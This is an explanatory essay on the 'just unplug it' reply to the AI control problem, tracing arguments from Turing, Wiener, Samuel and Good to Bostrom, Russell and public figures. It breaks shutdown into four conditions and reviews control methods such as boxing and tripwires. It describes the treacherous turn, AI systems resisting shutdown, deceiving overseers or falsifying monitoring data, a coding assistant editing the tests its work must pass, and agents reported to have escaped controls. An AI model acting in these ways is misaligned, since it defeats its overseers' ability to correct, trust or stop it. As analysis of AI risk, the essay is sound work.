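# The "just unplug it" retort and misreadings of the AI control problem

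## What was the control problem, and what does "just unplug it" say against it?

The control problem is the question of how people could keep a machine much more intelligent than themselves from acting against their interests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, named the problem, and his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) made it widely known. The unplug retort, made by many people, including some experts in artificial intelligence (AI), is that the problem is easy because people can always switch a dangerous machine off.

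Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind far better than the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains" (quoted in Agar, 2016, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*). A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. Bostrom's control problem is "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do".

Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have a goal that people would find worthwhile. His usual example, which he repeated in an interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine might get rid of people without any malice, because they could switch it off and it would then make fewer paperclips.

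Bostrom modelled the control problem on the "principal-agent problem" in economics. John Danaher, a legal scholar who summarised Bostrom's book in a series of posts, explains the background on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Someone who hires an agent to find a house faces a principal-agent problem because the agent cares more about the fee than about finding the right house, and knows things the buyer doesn't, such as how many houses he looked at. In an AI project, the sponsors face an ordinary version of this problem with the engineers they pay. The control problem is a second version, which the engineers face with the machine they build.

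### Why Bostrom wanted the problem solved first

Part of the reason is speed. Bostrom thought that a machine able to improve its own design might go from modest ability to superintelligence in a short time, which he calls an intelligence explosion. It could then have a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for enough power that nobody could constrain it. Any method of control would have to be in place before that. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, adds that once running, the machine would resist attempts to change its final goals, so its makers would get one chance to set them properly.

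Ordinary testing might not help either. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints a passage from the book in which Bostrom imagines decades of smarter systems proving safer. Self-driving vehicles crash less, and military robots hit fewer bystanders. Researchers then test a general AI in a closed environment, find it cooperative, and let it out, with fatal results. The machine had cooperated because doing so served its goals while it was weak, and it no longer needed to once it was strong. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. If he is right, a good safety record is poor evidence of how a machine will behave once it is strong enough to do without human approval.

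In a 2015 talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he again argued for early work. Building a superintelligence is hard and making it safe is harder, he said, so someone may build one that isn't safe. He granted that some parts of a solution may have to wait until engineers know the machine's design.

Agar thinks that Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty. He compares the control problem to making a better battery for electric cars, which nobody has done yet but which ordinary progress can be expected to deliver. He contrasts this with fetching a live tyrannosaur from the Cretaceous. He argues that machines gradually acquire agency, the ability to form plans and carry them out in the world, which gives people time to make the early agents friendly. Much of his argument therefore depends on whether progress really is gradual. But Agar also accepts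 that Bostrom's thought experiments support the claim that if a superintelligence formed the goal of wiping out humanity, people could probably do little to stop it. He is optimistic because he thinks such a machine is unlikely to arise, not because he thinks people could unplug it.

### Two families of method

Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what a machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals so that it does not want to do harm. The table draws on Danaher's two posts about the chapter, the IEET post for capability control and *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) for motivation selection.

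| Family | Method | What the makers would do | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing, or containment | Cut the machine off from networks, tools or people | The machine may talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out |
| Capability control | Incentives | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays best | It may come to distrust the people who hand out the rewards |
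| Capability control | Stunting | Give it slow hardware, little memory or little data | Too much makes it useless, too little leaves it dangerous |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Monitor it and shut the project down if it crosses a set line | It may evade the tripwire, or impatient developers may weaken it |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write the right rules or goals into it | Rules are vague: a coma also keeps people from harm |
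| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it modest aims in a narrow setting, such as answering questions | Even a correct answer may call for vast resources |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what people would want after long thought | A small error in the procedure could be disastrous |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start from a mind with good motives, such as a human one, and enhance it | Enhancement may magnify flaws or corrupt the motives |

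To illustrate the incentive method, Bostrom imagines a machine whose final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, which its makers hold and can destroy. The first string gives the machine 99 percent of its maximum possible utility, a numerical measure of how far it has met its goal. The second gives 99 percent of what remains, and so on, so all the later strings together add no more than 1 percent. Suppose that misbehaving carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next string, and cooperating a risk below 1 percent. The expected loss from the extra risk is then about as large as the most the machine could gain from all the later strings, so it does best to cooperate. Bostrom was not convinced, because the people running the scheme could make mistakes or lose office, and a machine that anticipated this might take precautions of its own.

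A tripwire is in effect an off switch with a detector attached, so Bostrom's list of control methods already included switching the machine off. He thought this was useful during development and in combination with other methods, but not enough.

Much of the work on the control problem is now called alignment, which usually means making an AI system's aims match what people intend, though usage varies. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a solution must avoid a "loss of control", in which AI systems acting against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet, and must also let people safely gain the main benefits of superintelligent machines. Resisting correction or shutdown is the first item on his list of behaviours that lead to loss of control.

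### The unplug retort and its four conditions

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Alan Turing had raised the possibility of switching machines off in 1951, though without much faith in it.

The retort has a good deal in its favor. A processor stops at once without electricity, however clever the program running on it. People own the buildings, the cables and the power stations, and every computer so far has had an off switch, or at least a plug. Best of all, the retort requires no theory of the machine's goals, because a power cut stops friendly and hostile programs alike. Motivation selection, with its difficult questions about human values, becomes unnecessary for safety. If the switch in the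 server room fails, people can cut the power further upstream. Brian Clegg, a reviewer quoted in the online reading guide *Superintelligence 13*, complained that Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station".

Nobody in the dispute denies the physics. The disagreement is over whether people would be in a position to use it, and for that four things have to be true:

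- Access: people can cut the power to all the hardware on which the system runs.
- Detection: they notice the danger in time.
- Decision: having noticed it, they choose to act.
- Non-interference: the machine does not stop them.

This breakdown is the report's own, not Bostrom's or his critics'. The retort answers the control problem only if all four conditions hold at once, for a superintelligence, when it matters. For example, a working switch doesn't help if nobody sees a reason to press it. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be only about 66%.

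The first case is a single computer in a locked room, with no network connection and an operator sitting beside the socket. Its power runs through one cable, and the operator can see everything it puts on its one screen. No hospital or bank depends on it, so switching it off would do little harm, and it has no means of acting on the cable or the door. All four conditions plausibly hold. Agar describes a similar real machine, Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. After the match, somebody switched it off. People who find the retort obvious probably have a machine like this in mind, and for such a machine they are right. The retort is less secure if the machine is a superintelligence, because it could persuade the operator to cooperate, and Bostrom did not expect containment to hold forever.

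The first difficulty in unplugging an AI service that runs in many data centres at once, with thousands of businesses relying on it, is access. Powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Herb Scribner, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Cutting the mains may not be enough even at one site. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. It adds that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could host a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the places that could have produced it. Colgan and colleagues think pulling the plug is unlikely to work if the system can set itself up on other hardware faster than people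 can detect it and issue an order.

Detection may fail because nobody can read everything that such a service does, and because of the treacherous turn. In one of Bostrom's variants of the turn, a machine malfunctions in some reassuring way and lets its makers shut it down, expecting them to draw the wrong lesson and put more trust in a successor with similar goals. This variant is especially awkward for the retort because people would have pressed the switch and still missed the danger.

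The decision to switch off the service is harder too, because whatever depends on it would also stop working. In his 2015 talk, Bostrom gave this dependence as his first answer to "we'd just shut it off", and asked where the off switch to the Internet was. A developer may also hesitate for commercial or legal reasons, and it may not be clear who has the final say. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that experts were still considering who would decide when to use an emergency stop.

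Bostrom and Russell focus most on the non-interference condition. Russell argues that a machine pursuing almost any objective will fail at it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. The other three conditions also depend on this one. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data so that they never saw a reason to give the order. Because the system would be working to cause these failures, they would not be independent, contrary to the assumption in the sum above.

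Some of these doubts apply even to systems well short of superintelligence. The Internet has no will and makes no plans, yet it would be very hard to switch off. These doubts don't refute the retort, and engineers or lawmakers might still make several of the conditions true of large services. But the ease of unplugging a machine in a locked room doesn't justify the same confidence about those services.

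Even a successful shutdown leaves part of the problem unsolved. By Carlsmith's standard, people who keep a dangerous machine switched off are safe but miss the benefits, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure". *Superintelligence 13* adds that a less careful group may meanwhile build an unconstrained machine.

### Two misreadings of "control"

People who say "just unplug it" often take Bostrom's "control problem" to be about having a switch for the machine. Bostrom was asking about everything a superintelligence would do while running, including what it would do about the switch. Being able to stop a machine is one valuable form of control, but it doesn't ensure that the machine does what we want, just as a sponsor who can dismiss an engineer at any time may still get bad work.

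Another misreading is that the control problem belongs to control theory, the branch of engineering that steers a system by measuring its state and feeding corrections back. A thermostat does this when it compares a room's temperature with the setting and turns the furnace on or off. A reader who takes Bostrom's phrase this way may reasonably wonder what is new, since engineers have long built such devices. But Bostrom's model was the house-buyer and the hired agent. The agent is hard to control because, unlike a furnace, it has interests of its own, knows more than the person who hired it, and may try to mislead that person.

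## How did Turing, Wiener and Samuel argue about switching machines off?

Turing raised the idea of cutting the power in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He supposed that machines might one day think more intelligently than people, and asked where that would leave us. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the passage at length. No recording of the talk survives, but Turing's script and a BBC transcript do, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004).

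By saying "even if", Turing granted only for the sake of argument that the switch would work. He argued that people would still face the humiliation of no longer being the cleverest species. He compared this to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which he said nobody worries about because those animals have lived beside us for so long without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

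Of the four conditions, Turing could take access for granted. Maurice Wilkes, who gave the last talk in the series, said that he could count the electronic computers then in operation on the fingers of one hand. According to Jones, Wilkes's machine at Cambridge typically ran for only minutes between failures in its early days, so keeping a computer running was a bigger problem than turning it off. Turing's phrase "at strategic moments" implies detection, since somebody would have to recognise those moments, but he did not explain how they would do so.

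Turing was less reassuring in another talk from about the same year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He did not mention the power supply in that passage. It is uncertain how seriously he meant it. Gonçalves reads these remarks as satire on intellectuals who feared for their own position, but thinks Turing believed such machines were possible. Neither talk gives a worked-out argument about safety.

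The BBC series also aired a disagreement that came back in 1960. Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer, had said that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Douglas Hartree, the first speaker, agreed with her, while Max Newman, the second, had reservations. Turing accepted that a machine does only what people order it to do, but denied that they must know "what the consequences of these orders are going to be".

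### Wiener's case against relying on the switch

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Computers were no longer rare by the time he took up the question of switching machines off. Hong (2004) reports in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 in 1961.

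Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, began with a popular belief he thought wrong, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many took this to mean that a machine stays subject to its makers and "at any time open to human interference", so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might come to rule mankind. This argument is very nearly the unplug retort, and people were making it half a century before Bostrom's book, so Bostrom's vocabulary cannot have first prompted it.

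Wiener's first objection was that machines can go beyond their designers, and his evidence was a checkers program. Simple game-playing programs score each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to suit the games that were won. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, the checkers program could beat the man who had written it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape their maker's "completely effective control". This slightly overstates the case, because a programmer who loses at checkers can still turn the computer off. The example does show that he may not foresee what the machine will do.

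Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but he argued that they might do so only long after it had finished, when their criticism would be useless. He compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and braked.

The last step of Wiener's argument bears most directly on the switch. He wrote that human action is feedback action, in which people do something, see what happens and correct themselves. To change a machine's course, people therefore need both a way to intervene and the information to know when they should. If the machine handles data faster than they can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

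He explained this with a comparison from medicine. A paralysed patient cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves, but his body doesn't tell him what position it is in, and so he cannot stand up. Wiener's point was that the second disability can be as serious as the first. An operator with a working switch and no timely knowledge of what the machine is doing is in the position of the ataxic patient. (Control engineers make a related distinction between controllability and observability.)

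A simple inequality makes the same point, although Wiener did not write one. Suppose that something goes wrong and the damage becomes irreversible after a time *T*. People need a time *d* to notice, *c* to decide what to do and *s* to cut the power. The switch prevents the damage only if

*d* + *c* + *s* < *T*.

People who offer the unplug retort are usually thinking of *s*, which may be a second or less. But if *d* alone is longer than *T*, a quicker switch makes no difference. Faster machines tend to shorten *T*, while *d* depends on how fast people can understand what they see.

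Wiener's best illustration is a bottle factory. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity, and unsaleable bottles pile up until he goes bankrupt, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory is broken, intelligent or rebellious, and the owner could have shut it down at any time during those six months. He would have avoided bankruptcy if he had checked the warehouse weekly, so the example supports only the limited conclusion that an off switch is as useful as the monitoring that goes with it. Wiener's worry becomes hard to answer when the machine is too fast or too complicated for anyone to monitor properly.

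Wiener's other illustration, the sorcerer's apprentice, fits less well. In the fable, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and almost drowns before his master comes home. Wiener added that if the boy had had to look for the stopping charm in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. The boy sees the water rising and wants to stop the broom, but has no means of doing so within reach. Of the four conditions, he therefore fails on access, whereas the factory owner fails on detection.

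Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In Bostrom's terms, he recommended motivation selection rather than better switches because he did not trust capability control. His most alarming case was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody has enough experience of nuclear war to train it on, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

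Wiener's argument about when to turn a machine off holds even if the machine never tries to prevent it. He came closest to describing a machine that resists in a passage on slavery. A slave-owner wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but no slave can be completely both, and many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. He expected the same difficulty with machines as they improved, though he did not describe one protecting its own power supply.

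### What Wiener added later

Wiener repeated the point in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). He wrote that he had heard again and again the retort that learning machines bring no new dangers because we can turn them off when we feel like it. He answered that people can do so effectively only if they know whether the danger point has come, and that building the machine does not guarantee that they will know.

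Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. When people pursue a goal in the ordinary way, he wrote, the feedback "goes through us", and they can turn back before it is too late. The risk of catastrophe is much greater if the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would hate to ride in a self-steering car on its first trial without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. So he was not against manual overrides, but the handle in his example is useful because the passenger can see the tree. Hong recalls a similar real case, in which the automatic control of John Glenn's spacecraft began to malfunction and Glenn insisted on steering it himself.

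The book also discusses "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, a pump that breaks down should empty itself of water rather than explode. Wiener thought such devices were legitimate against dangers that engineers already understand, but of very little value against dangers nobody has recognised. He thought they might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe but were not sufficient. Bostrom later took a similar view of tripwires.

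By this time Wiener was also worried about the decision to act. He thought some people like machines because they can avoid responsibility for a dangerous choice by leaving it to a machine. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, he blamed laziness or cowardice for the wish to leave such choices to computers, and said that if this ended badly it would be suicide, not murder by machine. He added that people might decide not to use computers in a particular case, but the fact that computers exist to be used "cannot be turned off".

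### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the checkers program in Wiener's article, disliked how Wiener had used it. His reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of it. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", Samuel wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. In his view, anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

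Samuel's argument is a fair answer to the fear that a computer will spontaneously develop purposes of its own and rebel. Wiener had partly invited it by bringing in Butler, genies and Greek slaves. If Samuel was right, the non-interference condition would seem to be met, since a machine without a will has no wish to defend itself.

But Wiener's main argument was about detection, and it doesn't depend on whether the machine has a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it. The genies in Wiener's stories are dangerous because they take instructions literally, which is roughly how Samuel understood computers to work. Turing's reply to Lovelace also applies, because a programmer who has put in everything that determines the result may still not know what it will be.

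Samuel more or less agreed with Wiener about speed. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports Samuel's explanation of why the program beat him. It used no information or technique that a person could not know, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel offered this as a reason not to think the computer superior to man. It is also a good reason to doubt that a person could check the analysis in time to stop the machine from acting on it. Burck mentions a similar warning from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that military computers might react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. He found their case one-sided, but granted that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

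Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he wrote of subsidiary intentions. If Russell is right that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to stay switched on, then staying on is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense. Philosophers now call this an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps to reach another. A machine can have such a goal without magic or a will, provided it can work out what its objective depends on. Samuel's checkers program could not work out that it needed to stay on, because it could look ahead on the board but had no representation of its own plug.

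Samuel allowed one apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him with an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection, would cost more than a billion billion dollars. This is wrong, because the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10.5 billion. Today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks. They are far from copies of the brain, but they get their abilities from training that adjusts their connections, not from rules that programmers write one by one. In that respect they are closer to Samuel's exception than to his checkers program. He expected people's control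 over a mechanical brain to grow with their understanding of it, which is reassuring only if they don't learn to build one before they understand it.

Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener. In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears largely unjustified. Two decades without a disaster were reasonable evidence about the computers of those decades, most of which ran programs that people had written step by step, but weaker evidence about the learning machines Wiener had in mind. Samuel also quoted with approval Wiener's opinion of 1952 that the danger lay not in any independent will but in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener's bottle factory of 1960 is a good example of that danger, so the two men disagreed less than Samuel thought.

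### Good's condition of docility

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, thought Samuel's kind of answer was out of date. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described the claim that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do as a cliché. He wrote that it was becoming less convincing now that computers could play checkers and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than the programmers would have found.

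Good relied on machines having the right motives. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, and in the 1962 essay he expected "properly 'motivated'" machines to make useful political and economic suggestions. He answered the objection that machines cannot have motives, since they feel no pleasure or pain, by saying that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives. He also considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one to replace itself, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He did not explain how the United Nations would control it, and the essay does not mention an off switch.

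Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), begins with the claim that man's survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can surpass any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected the "intelligence explosion" that Bostrom later wrote about. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this sentence almost always omit the condition.

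The unplug retort requires only that the machine not interfere with people reaching the switch. Good's condition of docility goes further, because he wanted the machine to help them. His idea is an early relative of what researchers now call corrigibility, a machine's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

Good hoped to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which is circular. A machine that gives honest advice on this is already under control in the most important respect. If it had other aims, it could give bad advice, and people less intelligent than the machine might not notice. Good's order of work is also the reverse of Bostrom's. It could work if the first machine were docile even though its makers did not fully understand it, but Good did not explain how they would make it docile.

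He found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. A few years later he advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In it, two astronauts agree to disconnect their ship's computer, which finds out and tries to kill them.

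## Who has said an AI can simply be switched off since 2014, and what did they claim?

After *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, interviewers asked politicians, company heads and television scientists about the problem it raised, and many gave reassuring answers. Some thought that a switch, or something like one, would be enough to stop a dangerous machine. Others thought superintelligence was so remote that nobody yet needed a way to stop it. This second view does not depend on any of the four conditions, but it offers no way to stop the machine if it arrives early.

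### Russell's list of dismissals

Russell gathered many of the dismissals in a 2019 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He had met dozens of them in articles and at conferences, and he thought some hardly worth refuting, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He spent longer on others, including one from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell answered that by this reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memories, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

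Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the fear of AI to weavers' fear of mechanical looms. Russell replied that Turing, Wiener and Good, who could not be called ignorant of the subject, had raised concerns. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell thought it might understand those problems very well and still have no reason to avoid them, because the goals people had given it did not account for them. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun argued that a machine would not seek power or protect itself unless someone designed it to.

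Russell wrote that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of being switched off and taken steps to prevent it. He said people can no more switch it off than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison works because everyone knows what would beat AlphaGo and what would stop a computer, but the hard part is doing it against an opponent that sees further ahead.

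The comparison with Go fits people's starting position less well. Go players begin with an empty board and take turns, whereas people own the hardware and decide whether a machine runs at all. Russell's reply therefore holds for a machine that is already superintelligent and has had time to prepare, but it does not show that people would fail to stop a weaker machine before it became superintelligent. He also named nobody who had offered the switch as an answer, so his estimate of how common that answer is rests on his own experience.

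### Obama and the power cord

The best-known remark about unplugging an AI comes from Barack Obama. He made it as president, in a White House conversation with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and Scott Dadich, the editor of Wired, for the November 2016 issue of the magazine, which Obama guest-edited. Wired put the conversation online on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reprinted the passage about Bostrom's work.

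Dadich had asked about the worry, shared by Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, that AI might outpace people's ability to understand it. After Obama's first answer, Ito said that a few people saw a fairly high chance of a general AI within ten years. Ito himself thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama added, "And you just have to have somebody close to the power cord," after which the transcript marks a laugh. He went on to say that when you see it about to happen, "you gotta yank that electricity out of ..."

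Obama was plainly joking, but he was building on Ito's idea. Ito had proposed watching for the breakthroughs, and Obama added a person who could act on what the watchers saw. The "it" that is about to happen most naturally refers to the arrival of general AI. If so, he was imagining that somebody would pull the cord before a superintelligence existed, when the machine could not yet resist much, and Russell's comparison with AlphaGo does not apply to that plan.

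The plan depends heavily on someone recognising the decisive breakthrough before the machine can use it, and Ito suggested only that people could follow the breakthroughs as they came. A researcher may not know that an advance was the last one needed until the system has shown what it can do. Obama also spoke of a single cord, which fits one experimental computer but is a poor description of a commercial service.

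Obama came closest to dismissing the risk earlier in the conversation, when he said his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile people using AI to break into computer systems. That is a judgement about timing and priorities, and the word "yet" leaves room to revise it. One of the nearer dangers he described was an algorithm told to get the nuclear codes and launch some missiles. If that was its only job and it could teach itself, he said, "then you've got problems". This is close to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which also pursues one narrow goal very effectively. Obama said the country would have to get better at cybersecurity to deal with this danger, and he did not suggest pulling a cord.

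### Davis, Nye, Schmidt and Trump

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015 in "Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence". He proposed giving a superintelligent machine an off switch that it could not block. Davis made this a requirement for the engineers to meet rather than assuming that the machine would not interfere. In Bostrom's terms, this is a form of capability control. Even if the switch worked perfectly, people would still have to notice the danger and decide to act.

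IEET's *Worrying about the Robo-pocalypse Is a First-World Problem* (2016) summarises the view of Bill Nye, the American science broadcaster, as being that if people build robots that want to kill us, we can just unplug them. The wording is the website's and not necessarily Nye's. As summarised, his claim assumes all four conditions even though the robots are hostile, and a robot that wanted to kill people would have an obvious reason to guard its plug.

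Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, spoke in 2016 of people turning computers off. He gave a fuller position in March 2026 on the panel of the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. He argued that today's systems predict the next word and that people set their objectives for them. He drew a red line at recursive self-improvement, the point at which a system begins to learn on its own. He said humanity would then have to decide what to allow, and he expected serious regulation. If superintelligence did come, he thought there was plenty of evidence that people could contain and direct it. He did not say what the evidence was, and since no superintelligence exists, it can only come from weaker systems.

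Schmidt's method of control was "AI that controls AI". This could help with Wiener's problem, because an AI monitor reads faster than a person and so could shorten the time people need to notice that something has gone wrong. But people would then depend on the monitor and would need a way to tell whether it was reliable.

An exchange at the debate bears on the non-interference condition. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the programming assistant Claude Code sometimes edits the tests its work is supposed to pass. Schmidt answered that it would do all the steps if the user told it to. "Sometimes," said Soares. "It will, trust me," Schmidt replied. Telling an AI to accept shutdown would be enough if Schmidt were right about all future systems, but if even some of them follow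 instructions only sometimes, people need a switch that works without the machine's cooperation.

Schmidt mentioned switching off an AI only once that evening, when he predicted that by 2030 everyone would have an AI assistant that works overnight, "and you can turn it off if you don't like it". He was not talking about superintelligence. He is very likely right that people will be able to turn off their assistants, but doing so ends only one customer's use and leaves the data centres running.

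President Donald Trump made the strongest claim for an off switch but gave the least detail about it. Scribner reported on 10 September 2026 that Trump had said of AI systems that we "always have something to stop them", and had continued, "We'll have a little gear. Boom. 'I really don't like that robot.'" Scribner took this as a hint at the kill switches that AI companies were developing. Trump seems to have pictured a robot that somebody can see, dislike and stop. The incident that had alarmed people that summer involved no such robot. In July, AI agents made by OpenAI had escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

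Four days later, on 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax in posts quoted by ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". These posts give a different reason for calm from his earlier statement, since the little gear would be unnecessary if the danger were a hoax. The remark about the president concerns the decision to act, and Trump said that his administration had already stopped the AI company Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A president may well be able to make a company shut a system down, but this helps only while the company can still do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written two days before Trump's posts that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in July might be able to take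 over the entire internet.

The table sorts the five claims by the conditions they rely on.

| Speaker | How people would stop the machine | Conditions the speaker addressed | Main condition left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, 2015 | With a built-in switch that the machine cannot block | Access and non-interference | Detection |
| Nye, 2016 | By unplugging it | Access | Non-interference |
| Obama, 2016 | By pulling the cord just before the breakthrough | Detection and access | Access, once a system runs in many places |
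| Schmidt, 2026 | With other AI systems, and regulation at a red line | Detection and decision | Non-interference |
| Trump, 2026 | With "a little gear" and a strong president | Access and decision | Detection |

Of these five, only Davis proposed a way to keep an AI from interfering with being switched off. Obama's claim didn't depend on the AI not interfering, provided people acted early enough. The claims by Nye, Schmidt and Trump did, and in these remarks none of the three gave a reason to expect that it wouldn't interfere.

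### People who thought superintelligence too remote

Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, said that worrying about superintelligent AI was like worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He did not claim that people could switch such a machine off. Russell answered that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also found the comparison misleading because few people were trying to move billions of others to Mars, while companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggested that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

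Three panellists from industry took Ng's side at the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*. John Giannandrea, who led search and AI at Google, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person, was "years, decades away", so he spent little time on it. He pointed out that Google's Go program could not play tic-tac-toe unless somebody programmed it to, while a child who learns chess can pick up both. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, said that a computer needed about 750 pictures to learn to recognise a cat, while his small daughter had needed one, shown many times. He added that a single graphics chip used 250 watts and a narrow task took thousands of them, while the brain uses 20 watts. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum, said that nobody needed to worry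 about general AI yet.

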